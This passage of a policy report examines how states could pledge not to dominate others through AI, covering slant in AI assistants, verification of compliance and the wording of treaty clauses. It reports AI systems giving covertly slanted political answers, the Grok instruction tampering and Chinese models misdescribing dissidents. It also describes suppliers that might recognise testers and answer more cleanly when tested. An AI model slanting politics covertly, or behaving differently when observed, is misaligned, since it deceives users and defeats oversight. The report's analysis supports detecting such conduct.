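A slant in an AI system's answers may be deliberate, the result of a law meant for the state's own population, or unintended. These cases should be judged differently, even if the answers look identical.

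The crudest way to deliberately slant an AI assistant's answers is to instruct it to do so. In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up violence against white South Africans in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. People noticed because the replies were absurd, but an instruction to describe one treaty a little more warmly would be much harder to detect.

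*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that China's 2023 rules on generative AI legally require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese weapons scientist. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests censorship, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused it.

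The rules cover services offered to the public in China, but they may also affect users elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request about another country. The models also refused some requests to organise people in support of the government. The pattern appeared in models whose weights anyone can download, and a restriction trained into the weights is copied with them. A student in B could therefore encounter China's domestic censorship on a computer in B, even if no one in Beijing had considered B.

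The United States has a milder rule. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only AI models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity programmes as an ideology to avoid. The order binds government buyers, but it could also affect the models other customers use, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for them.

Unintended bias can enter at either stage of training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training by asking them which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in invented incidents, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Alibaba's Qwen was almost evenly split on China before post-training, but afterwards the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction their maker's location would suggest,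 though most moved much less than Qwen, and seven is a small sample. The experiment cannot separate the effects of deliberate choices in post-training from those of the many small judgements made by staff who share the assumptions of the place where they live.

The text a model is trained on also affects its political answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one open training collection matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an American model, Llama 2, on as few as 6,400 such documents. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, models asked in a country's own language were more favourable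 to its government where the press was less free. That comparison shows only a correlation. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, found the same pattern in current models.

Models that search the web can retrieve state media directly. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited (2026)* reports that AI systems, when asked questions in a country's own language, cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic.

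This makes open and covert influence harder to distinguish. A's state broadcaster puts its name on its articles, so readers know the source. An assistant trained on those articles may repeat their claims without naming the broadcaster. A could therefore openly publish huge quantities of material in B's language and have a hidden effect on people who never read it. A pledge should treat this as covert influence if A publishes the material for models to train on, but not if A is only broadcasting as usual, because then it has not hidden anything.

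It also means that a model's lean need not favour the country that built it. If B's government controls B's press, A's assistant may flatter that government when people write to it in B's language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models (2026)* put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to three American models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages. The balance between pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian answers changed with the language.

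### The assistant and the treaty

Suppose half of B's adults use an assistant made by a company in A. While B debates the treaty, researchers in B find that the assistant slightly favors A's position. It presents A's arguments as facts and attributes B's objections to "critics". Nobody can find an instruction that would explain this.

B should first check whether the lean is real. *Poli-Bias (2026)* compared how models analysed conflicts when the countries' names changed, and found differences in argument even between fictional countries. The differences specific to real rivals were mostly in framing and in who the models said had done what. B's researchers would need to test the same questions with invented countries, in several languages, and on assistants from other countries.

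If the lean is real but nobody intended it, A has not broken a pledge about conduct. A's government did nothing, and the company's choices do not normally count as A's acts in law. B has a stronger complaint under the position reading, because A may be able to order the company to increase the lean at any time. But B can respond by publishing the results, requiring the company to warn users, or paying for a second assistant.

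The case changes if, six months before the debate, A's government told the company to favour the treaty in answers to users in B and to keep the order secret. B's citizens read the same sentences as before, but A has now tried to steer B's decision while hiding its role. The order makes the company's conduct A's own and shows A's purpose. It should count as a breach even if the answers were all accurate and the treaty failed, since nobody could work out how many votes the answers changed. Whether A also broke general international law would still depend on whether hidden persuasion can be coercion, so the pledge should name this conduct rather than rely on the word "coercion".

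| What lies behind the lean | Is it A's act? | Would it break a pledge not to manipulate B's public covertly? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended it | No | No |
| The company's owner favours the treaty and had the assistant trained accordingly | No | No, unless A promised to prevent this |
| A published law makes every assistant sold in A follow A's official line, and the company uses the same model abroad | The law is; the choice to use the model abroad may not be | Probably not, if users in B are told |
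| A's officials learn of an accidental lean and privately tell the company not to fix it | Yes | Yes |
| A secretly orders the lean | Yes | Yes |
| A openly asks the company to correct a false statement about the treaty | The request is | No |

The published law is the hardest of these. A can say that it was regulating its own market, and B could have read the law. But most of B's citizens won't have read it, and A knows that. A could deal with this fairly easily by requiring its companies either to remove the restriction from models they supply abroad or to tell users about it.

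A could also promise to publish any request it makes to an AI company about how a model should treat another country's politics. Officials would object that some requests must stay secret, such as a warning that terrorists are using a model to recruit. A narrow exception could cover those without including treaties. Publication matters more for these requests than for the private lobbying of newspapers, which governments already do, though A may see no reason to treat the two differently. An editor who gives in changes one newspaper, which its readers can compare with others, while a change to the assistant reaches half of B's adults in private conversations that nobody else sees.

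## What other states could observe

If B believes that A has broken its pledge, it has to convince other states. To do that, it may need to prove four things: the act itself, who carried it out, what they wanted, and the baseline for judging the act. How many B needs depends on the wording of the pledge. B has to prove only the first two if the pledge bans entering the systems that run B's power grid, but all four if it bans coercion.

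The table rates how easily B could prove each fact to outsiders.

| Conduct | The act | Its author | Its purpose | The baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic coercion | Easy if A acts in public; hard if A makes a private threat | Easy, because only a government can set a tariff | Hard, because A usually has several reasons | Fairly easy, because old tariff rates are on record, though A may dispute which date counts |
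| Conditions on access to AI | Easy for a cut-off; hard for a slow licence, which looks like ordinary delay | Easy for a government order; hard if a minister gives a company a quiet instruction | Hard, because A can give a security reason for almost any term | Easy for a service that B already uses; hard for one that A never supplied |
| Cyber operations | Easy for disruption; hard for planted access | Hard, and B's best evidence may be secret | Fairly easy for access to a power grid; hard for stolen files | Easy, because B's systems worked and nobody else had a right to be inside |
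| Influence on information | Hard, because fake accounts resemble real ones and a slant shows only over many answers | Hard, because the slant may come from a company or from training data | Hard, because the slant may be unintended | Very hard, because nobody can say what a neutral model would answer |

Everyone could see Trump's tariff threat against Canada in 2025 and knew who had made it, but he gave more than one account of what he wanted. The purpose of hidden access to a power grid is easier to infer, but B's engineers may take years to discover the access, and then they have to work out who planted it.

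Private threats leave the least evidence. Suppose A's ambassador tells B's finance minister over dinner that chip licences will be slow next year unless B drops its digital tax. B knows what was threatened, by whom and why, but outsiders have only B's word for it. B may also prefer to call the result a deal, as Canada did.

### Counting threats and sanctions

Researchers have recorded economic pressure for decades. One dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, drew on newspapers and counted threats separately from imposed sanctions, but it stops in 2005. The Global Sanctions Data Base covers later years and classifies sanctions by type, aim and success. It has to rely heavily on the aims that governments declare, so it could not have settled the dispute between Belarus and the United States over the real purpose of the American sanctions.

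Counting only the sanctions a state imposes would miss much of the coercion that works, and would miss all of it if the state's threats always succeeded. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that if sanctions are a tool of pressure, governments should threaten them often and impose them rarely, because a target that gives in makes the sanction unnecessary.

Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, looked for both threats and measures in what companies tell investors. They gave language models hundreds of thousands of documents, mostly analysts' reports and transcripts of calls in which executives answer investors' questions. A model first picked out the documents that discussed tariffs, sanctions, export controls or similar policies. It then answered about 55 questions on each document that discussed tariffs, sanctions or export controls. The questions included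 which government was applying pressure, against whom, through which companies and products, and whether it had acted or only threatened to.

The results look plausible. The numbers rise during well-known trade disputes, and most of the pressure comes from the United States and China, mainly against each other. The method also picked up narrower episodes, such as an American threat to impose tariffs on Colombia unless it accepted military planes carrying deportees. The team's online chart, the Global Capital Allocation Project's *Geoeconomic Monitor*, shows the share of calls each quarter in which companies report effects from these policies, and separates policies in force from those that companies expect.

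B could use this kind of data to show that A's export licences had slowed for B's companies and nobody else's, even if A had announced nothing. But Clayton and colleagues point out several gaps in it. Executives may be reluctant to speak candidly about pressure from their own government, and those at A's chip companies would be in that position. An event that matters greatly to a small developing country may never come up on a multinational's call. Pressure can also make companies drop out of the data, as many Russian ones did after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A threat that only B's ministers heard would not appear in the data.

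B should also check which model was used, since language models can be biased towards one side in international disputes. Clayton and colleagues ran the analysis on American and Chinese models and found that switching models usually changed the answers more than rewording the instructions did. They judged the overall error to be about as large as in well-regarded surveys. An error of that size is acceptable for tracking a trend across thousands of companies, but it makes the results a weak basis for accusing A over a single licence.

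### Working out who broke in

Investigators attribute a cyber operation by comparing its code, servers, victims and the hackers' working hours with those of earlier operations. Governments can also use intercepted messages or reports from spies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that cyberattacks cannot generally be attributed reliably. It gives this as a reason why they are widespread while wars between states are rare, since a state that expects to stay anonymous has less to fear from punishment.

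Hackers do try to mislead investigators. In 2015 a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate took the French television channel TV5Monde off the air, and investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky showed that one of the main traces was a forgery, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military officers with the attack.

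Investigators saw through both deceptions, and governments now name a culprit for many of the largest operations. The United States and Britain took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. Western governments took less than three months to blame Russia for the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat. But nobody can calculate how often governments name the wrong culprit. They name one only when they are confident and it suits them, they publish little of their evidence, and the accused state almost always denies responsibility.

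A state that publishes more evidence to prove a violation may reveal how it found out and lose the source. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. When the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, some independent experts found the published evidence unconvincing. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years, which the government could hardly have said at the time.

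A small state depends on outside investigators. Albania broke off relations with Iran in September 2022 over an attack on its government's computer systems, which Microsoft and the FBI had helped it investigate. If A were the attacker, B could not count on A's police, and A's security companies might hesitate to accuse their own government, so B would do well to arrange help from a third country in advance.

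### Testing an assistant for slant

Outside researchers can swap countries' names in experiments to test whether an AI assistant favours A, and they do not need A's permission. The results can show that the assistant favours A, but not who made it do so or why.

B can establish the baseline more easily if it starts early. Suppose an assistant favours a treaty with A in 50% of its answers before a government order and 52% afterwards. Under the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 9,800 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. B can easily afford that many, but someone must collect the earlier answers before the company changes the model. Monthly testing would therefore be more useful to B than a large investigation after the vote.

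A company that wanted to hide the slant could also try to recognise the testers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a dishonest supplier might spot a test from its wording or the tester's internet address and give cleaner answers. B could reduce this risk by asking ordinary users to donate their conversations.

### What AI verification can check

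Research is growing on how states could check that others keep agreements about AI, and most of it concerns how developers build and test their systems. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as independently confirming properties such as how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety tests were done properly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the computing power spent on training as a proxy for danger, because safety is still too poorly understood to write into a rule.

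Baker and colleagues distinguish between uses of computing power that a state has declared and uses that it has not. For declared uses, B would confirm that A's models and their outputs came from the computations A reported, then test whether they met the agreed rules. For undeclared uses, B would check that the declared work accounted for all the computing capacity of A's known data centres, and look for data centres that A had not mentioned.

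They describe six largely independent ways to do this. Security features inside AI chips could keep a protected record of what the chips run. Devices attached to the cables could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters could show whether a data centre was doing more work than A had declared. The other three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. A state could probably evade the hardware methods until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

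Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could within about five years if they made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons. Every inspection also risks exposing secrets, since a team checking for a forbidden model may learn where A's military keeps its chips.

Cryptography can reduce this drawback. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. All sides could inspect a piece of code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another. Such experiments use confidential computing, which is already available in many new AI chips. But chipmakers designed it to protect commercial secrets, and Harack would not rely on it to withstand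 a determined effort by the United States or China. One proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both sides guard and inspect.

### From building AI to using it on others

A non-domination pledge is mostly about what A does to other states, and verification of that conduct is much weaker. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that are solely about intent, because no evidence could show whether a state was keeping them. A promise not to use AI "to control" B is partly about intent.

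Better chips would not solve this. Aarne and Petrie studied chips with a built-in processor that could report or block certain computations. They point out that whether a use is malicious usually doesn't depend on the computation. A model searching for weaknesses in a power company's software performs the same computation whether the results will help the company fix them or help A break in. A chip might not even be able to detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

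Scale is another problem. Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and most of their methods could miss smaller ones. A would not need that many chips to break into B's tax office. A large disinformation operation might reach that scale, but checks on A's public products would miss it because A would not be selling it. To look for it, B would need access to the records of A's intelligence agencies, which A would be less willing to share than any others.

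Verification could be more useful for a pledge about supply. B can easily see whether a promised shipment of chips has arrived. If A has promised B access to its best model, the methods Baker and colleagues describe could in principle confirm that the answers come from that model rather than a weaker or altered copy. This would make it harder for A to supply a secretly slanted version to B alone.

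B would also want to know whether its new chips contained a hidden off switch. Suppose A had tampered with 1,000 chips in a very large shipment. If B examined one chip in every thousand at random, it would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip, following a calculation by Aarne and Petrie. B's engineers would still have to recognise the alteration, and they might miss it. People have long suspected that America's National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards that anyone could inspect.

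### Proving that nothing is hidden

State A can show that it has a powerful AI system by using it, but showing that it has no other is much harder, because State B would have to rule out every place where another could be. State B would also have to keep checking, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain it with little compute to do what the tested version refused to do.

Counting chips helps because A cannot secretly use the chips that B can account for. But AI needs so many chips that even a small percentage missing from the count is a large number. Suppose A has 10 million chips and inspectors account for 99%. The missing 100,000 could run a very large secret programme. Even at 99.9%, 10,000 would be missing, which is above Baker and colleagues' threshold for large-scale AI development. A might also have made chips that never entered the count. Aarne and Petrie think that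 a census could cover nearly all advanced chips, but that it would be very hard to prove conclusively that a government has no secret data centre, partly because governments can press companies to falsify their records.

Spies and satellites would help B search. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and people may notice if a group of leading researchers suddenly change jobs. Satellite pictures show roughly how big a data centre is, but they don't show what it computes.

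Failing to prove a negative can be disastrous. Harack and colleagues recount that Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because Saddam Hussein feared they would learn secrets about his personal security that his enemies could use. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. A might likewise refuse an inspection to protect secrets unrelated to the pledge, and B might wrongly conclude that A was hiding a violation.

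### If A might not get caught

A model in Patell and Guest's appendix shows when a promise can restrain even an aggressive state. State A is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating state B, or aggressive and gains *V*. (In the earlier model of preventive war, *V* stood for B's loss.) B does not know which type A is. A makes a promise and suffers a penalty *m*, such as damage to its reputation, only if it breaks that promise. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

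An aggressive A gets *V* − *m* if it breaks the promise and zero if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if *V* ≤ *m*. If B knows that the penalty *m* is at least *V*, B can wait without knowing whether A is aggressive.

As with cheap talk, both kinds of A make the same promise in this model, so B learns nothing from it about A's character. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive A is so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. B can then use the promise to tell the two kinds apart, but only if the penalty is at least *V* + *c*.

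In the model, everyone notices a breach and the penalty always follows. The rest of this calculation is this report's extension and does not come from Patell and Guest. Let *q* be the probability that others detect a breach, and *r* the probability that they then agree it was a breach. A's expected penalty is then *qrm*, so if A cares only about its average result, it keeps the promise only if *V* ≤ *qrm*.

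Suppose *V* is 100 and *m* is 150. The promise holds if detection and agreement are both certain. If each is 80% likely, the expected penalty is 96, which is less than *V*, so an aggressive A breaks the promise. If each is 90% likely, the expected penalty is about 122 and the promise holds.

This also shows where B should put its effort. Everyone sees a public tariff threat (*q* = 100%), but they agree it is a breach only half the time (*r* = 50%), so the expected penalty is 75. More spying would not raise it, but a clearer definition could. For planted access to a power grid, with invented values of 30% for *q* and 90% for *r*, the expected penalty is about 41. Even perfect agreement would raise it only to 45, so B would do better to spend its money on finding intruders.

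A larger penalty could make up for poor detection, but for the power grid it would have to be nearly four times *V*. A penalty of that size is hard to imagine, since Patell and Guest doubt that a state with a decisive advantage would care much about its reputation.

### When the alarm is wrong

B's monitoring can also lead it to accuse A falsely. Suppose A has a 2% chance of breaching the pledge in any quarter, and B's system raises an alarm in 80% of quarters with a breach and 10% of those without one. Over 1,000 quarters, A would breach the pledge in 20, and B would detect 16 of those breaches. B's system would also raise 98 false alarms in the other 980 quarters, so only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, would be correct.

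Most of the system's alarms are false because breaches are rare, not because the system is especially inaccurate, and a pledge that works makes breaches rarer still. If B cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to 1%, about 62% of alarms would be right. Alternatively, B could keep the 10% rate and wait until a second system with the same error rates also raised an alarm. Then about 57% of its accusations would be right, though it would catch only 13 of the 20 breaches. This works only if the two systems make their mistakes independently, which they would not do if both relied on the same satellite pictures or the same informant.

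False alarms also weaken the promise, because A may be punished for a breach it did not commit. Suppose *q* is 90% and *r* is 80%, which makes the expected penalty 108, enough to restrain an A that would gain 100 by breaking the promise. If B's system also gives false alarms 10% of the time, and others believe them just as readily, A's expected penalty is 12 even if it keeps the promise. Breaking it then adds only 96 to that penalty, less than the 100 A would gain, so A has reason to break it.

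Automatic punishment would make these errors dangerous. Patell and Guest consider a switch that would cut the power to A's most important military data centres if evidence showed that A had launched a first strike. With the error rates above, the switch would cut the power wrongly about six times for every time it did so correctly. A rival could also forge the evidence, and Patell and Guest note that faking an attack may be easier than hiding one from physical sensors. Because most alarms would be false, an alarm would give B reason to question A and look for other evidence, but not to retaliate.

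### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

States have sometimes avoided arguing about purpose by writing rules about an observable stand-in, a visible fact used in place of an invisible one such as intent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, included such a rule for large radars.

A large radar that warns of approaching missiles can also help guide the interceptors that shoot them down, and a satellite picture cannot show which use its owner intends. The treaty therefore used a radar's location and direction as a proxy for its purpose. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they could give warning but would be badly placed to help defend the interior.

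In mid-1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was roughly 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and it faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, both its location and its orientation broke the rule.

The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty exempted radars built for that purpose, so the dispute returned to what the radar was for, the question the siting rule was meant to avoid. American officials replied that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for watching satellites. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later his administration called it a definite violation.

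Moscow also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped modernising those radars, but Washington refused to treat the cases as equal.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress and their advisers walk around the site. They found the installation unfinished and poorly built, and thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union meant to use it to guide interceptors. Moscow suspended construction the next month. In 1988 the United States said it would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar.

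Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to an Egyptian pyramid, had been an open violation of the treaty. He also said that Soviet leaders had not learned the whole truth at once. Even a government that wants to answer an accusation honestly may therefore not know what its own military has done.

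According to later accounts by Soviet officials, the radar was meant to warn of missiles from submarines in the north Pacific, and planners chose an inland site because building in the far north would have cost more. If so, the Americans who suspected preparations for a nationwide missile defence were mistaken about its purpose, though the United States was still right that the radar broke the treaty. It had been able to see where the radar stood and which way it faced since 1983. If the treaty had banned all large radars of this type from the interior, whatever their purpose, the Soviet Union would have had much less to argue about for the next six years.

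## Writing a definition that can be applied

The treaty's siting rule for radars applied to something a satellite could photograph. Drafters could not write a whole non-domination pledge that way, because several methods of control leave nothing to photograph and others do not exist yet. They could instead forbid domination in general words and leave each case to judgement, or forbid a closed list of acts. They could also combine a general ban with a list of examples. The UN spent decades producing a definition of this kind for aggression.

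### The 1974 definition of aggression

The UN Charter lets the Security Council act against aggression but does not define the term. The Soviet Union proposed a definition in 1950. Elizabeth Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression* that the expert who studied the question for the UN thought aggression was "not susceptible of definition", and that three special committees failed before a fourth succeeded in 1974. The Cold War was part of the reason for these failures, but some governments also worried that any list of acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading.

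The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* starts with a broad description: a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another. It then lists seven kinds of act that qualify, including invasion, bombardment, blockading ports and sending armed bands. The Security Council may find that other acts are aggression too. Using force first, in violation of the UN Charter, is presumptive evidence of aggression, but the Council may decide otherwise, for instance because the act was too minor. No political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression, though the definition doesn't change when the use of force is lawful.

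The Security Council has scarcely ever used the 1974 definition of aggression, according to Wilmshurst, but other bodies have. To reach agreement on armed bands, the drafters had narrowed one item in its list of acts from organising and supporting such bands to "sending" them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice treated that item as customary law and held that merely supplying weapons to foreign rebels is not an armed attack. This helped defeat the American claim to have been defending El Salvador against Nicaragua. The definition's seven acts later became the core of the crime of aggression at the International Criminal Court, and the General Assembly cited the definition in March 2022 when it deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A definition can therefore be useful even if the body it was written for ignores it, and a compromise over a single verb can affect a court case years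 later.

A list's usefulness depends on how well its terms are defined. In a 1972 agreement on nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes an official account of the dispute. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, and the Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile large enough to alarm the United States, which had to concede that the deployment did not violate the agreement. The two sides later agreed on a dividing line based on weight. B might also announce its own reading of A's pledge, but the announcement is worth much less if A rejects it at once.

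Patell and Guest give an example closer to AI. A 2014 bill in the US Congress would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-run weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

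### A sample clause

The clause below is this report's illustration. No state has proposed it.

1. A will not use its superior AI, or other states' dependence on it, to control or subjugate another state.
2. In particular, A will not do any of the following, or direct or help anyone else to do it:
   - threaten to cut off AI that a state already uses unless the state changes a decision it is entitled to make for itself;
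   - disable AI chips or models that people in another state lawfully own;
   - enter, or keep access to, the systems that run another state's power, water or hospitals;
   - secretly ask or order an AI supplier to change how its products treat another state's politics.
3. Other states may presume that A has broken paragraph 1 if it does any of the following and does not show within 30 days that an exception applies:
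   - cuts off AI that another state's hospitals or public services use and have paid for, or lets a company under its jurisdiction do so, with less than 200 days' notice;
   - imposes or threatens trade penalties because a state taxes or regulates A's AI companies, or builds AI of its own;
   - bars sales of AI technology to a state that accepts the safeguards A requires of other buyers.
4. Self-defence against an armed attack and measures ordered by the UN Security Council are exceptions to the whole pledge. Proportionate countermeasures, and safety or non-proliferation controls that A applies evenly, are exceptions to paragraph 3 only.
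5. A will notify the affected state before it does anything in paragraph 3, or within three days in an emergency. If an AI system under A's jurisdiction breaks into a network in another state, A will report it within three days of finding out. A will meet any state that complains within 14 days.
6. These acts are examples. An independent panel may find that another act of similar gravity breaks paragraph 1.

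The clause forbids four acts outright because B would not have to guess at A's motives for them. A threat comes with a demand, which shows what A wants. Disabling someone else's chips is close to sabotage, and access to a power grid's controls has few innocent uses. An honest request to an AI company about another country's politics can usually be made in public.

Governments sometimes have good reasons for the acts in paragraph 3. A may have discovered that a model helps people make bioweapons, or B's tax may break a trade agreement. A knows its reasons and B cannot see them, so it makes sense for A to explain them. This idea comes from the 1974 definition, which expects the state that uses force first to justify itself but does not automatically condemn it.

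A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. It does not excuse breaking the outright bans, because A would then call every threat a countermeasure. A loses little by this, since the ban on threats does not protect decisions B is not entitled to make, such as staying in a neighbour it has invaded. Self-defence would let A attack a power grid in a war, but not plant hidden access in one during peacetime. A would probably insist on a separate arrangement with its main rival about such access.

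### How a determined A would get round it

A could threaten B without making a demand, for example by slowing chip licences after every vote it dislikes. B's diplomats would soon notice the pattern. A could also threaten to withhold its next model, which B does not use yet. Because models go out of date quickly, that threat might be nearly as strong as a threat to cut off a model B already uses. But a ban that also covered future products would rule out many ordinary conditions of sale.

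The ban on disabling property has a simpler weakness. A can rent out its chips and models instead of selling them, so that B owns nothing the ban would protect. The notice period would then be B's main protection, but A could weaken it by sending every customer a new notice every month, so that 200 days had always passed since an earlier notice. Drafters could prevent this by requiring each notice to state a date and to lapse if A does not act on that date.

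The ban on access to power, water and hospitals leaves out banks and telephone networks. Adding them would protect B better, but spies often target them, so A would be less likely to sign. A might not need to keep access even to the listed systems if its AI could break in again at any time. A minister could also say in a speech what patriotic companies should do, and companies could act on that without a secret request from A.

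The word "evenly" would cause the most argument. A could write a rule in neutral language that only B fails, such as a requirement that data centres belong to companies with headquarters in A. The test suggested earlier for export rules helps here, because B could not satisfy this rule by handling the technology safely. If A says that its reasons are secret, it could show them to the panel in private, but refusing to show them to anyone should leave the presumption in place.

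### How the three wordings compare

In the table, the general standard is paragraph 1 alone, and the closed list is only the four acts that the clause forbids outright. The cases come from earlier sections, with variants where a detail changes the answer.

| What A does | General standard | Closed list | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgrows every other economy while selling freely | Disputed | No breach | No breach |
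| Outgrows the others while barring sales that would help B catch up | Disputed | No breach | Presumed breach if B accepts the usual safeguards |
| Threatens tariffs over B's tax on A's AI companies | Disputed | No breach | Presumed breach |
| Threatens to cut off the AI in B's hospitals over a UN vote | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Cuts off the same AI overnight and demands nothing | Probably no breach | No breach | Presumed breach |
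| Hides access in B's power grid and never uses it | Disputed | Breach | Breach |
| Does nothing, while an assistant made in A leans its way by accident | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
| Secretly orders that lean | Disputed | Breach | Breach |

The general standard leaves five of the eight cases in dispute. One of them is the hidden access, which could do B more damage than anything else in the table. A would say it has not controlled anybody, while B would say it is already under A's control. The other two wordings settle this case because they depend only on which systems A entered.

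The closed list and the sample clause give different results for barred sales, tariffs and a cut-off without a demand. Under the list, none of the three is a breach, so A needs no justification. That is hard to accept for the cut-off, since B's patients are in the same danger whether or not A wanted something. Under the sample clause, A would have to justify itself. If it withdrew a dangerous model from all foreigners but kept it available at home, roughly what Washington first ordered in June 2026, A would say that it had treated every foreign state alike. B would ask why the model was safe in the hands of A's own citizens. The clause does not resolve this dispute, and A's negotiators would probably prefer to leave it open.

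The verdict on the tariff depends on which companies the tax covers. Canada's tax fell on large technology companies in general, so a government in Washington's position could deny that it was defending AI companies. If the tax broke a trade agreement, a proportionate countermeasure might recover roughly what the companies lost, but a tariff on all of B's exports would go far beyond that.

None of the wordings gives B much protection if A simply grows. The standard at least lets B complain, although A could reject the complaint just as easily. The sample clause applies only if A holds B back on purpose. If B mainly fears that A will end up with nearly all of the world's output, B needs an agreement to share control or keep a balance of power, for which a promise about conduct is a poor substitute.

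### Who would decide

Without any special arrangement, each state decides for itself whether the pledge has been broken. B can accuse A the same day without anyone's permission, but A will always find itself innocent.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission for their 1972 arms agreements. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner, and the commission met at least twice a year, or sooner if either side asked. It met in private and had no power to rule against either government.

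It still settled a good deal. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations heard that by 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance. In 1973 American intelligence spotted new silos that would have been a violation if they were meant for missiles. The Soviet side said they were control posts, and the United States eventually concluded that they were. When the Americans complained that an air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, the Soviet side denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet Union complained about large shelters over American missile silos. Washington said the shelters only kept off the weather, but it reduced their size by almost half. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, thought privacy helped because either side could raise a doubt without outsiders concluding that the agreements were failing.

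The commission was much less useful against a government that knew it was in the wrong. American officials raised the Krasnoyarsk radar at the commission for more than five years. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty. George Washington University has published the note. B would have less to bargain with than Moscow did, because A might have few complaints that it wanted B to answer.

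A court could rule against A only if A accepted its jurisdiction. Even then, Iran's thirty-year wait over the Algiers Accords suggests that B might need another remedy in the meantime. A neutral panel could work faster if it only had to establish the facts and give an opinion. There is a precedent from 1904, when Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. Britain and Russia came close to war but agreed to an inquiry by five admirals. The admirals found there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation.

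For the sample clause, a commission and a panel would work best in sequence. A and B would first talk privately in the commission, which might resolve an accident or a misunderstanding. If that failed, B could ask the panel for a public finding within a fixed time. Other states would then decide how to respond.

### Material breach

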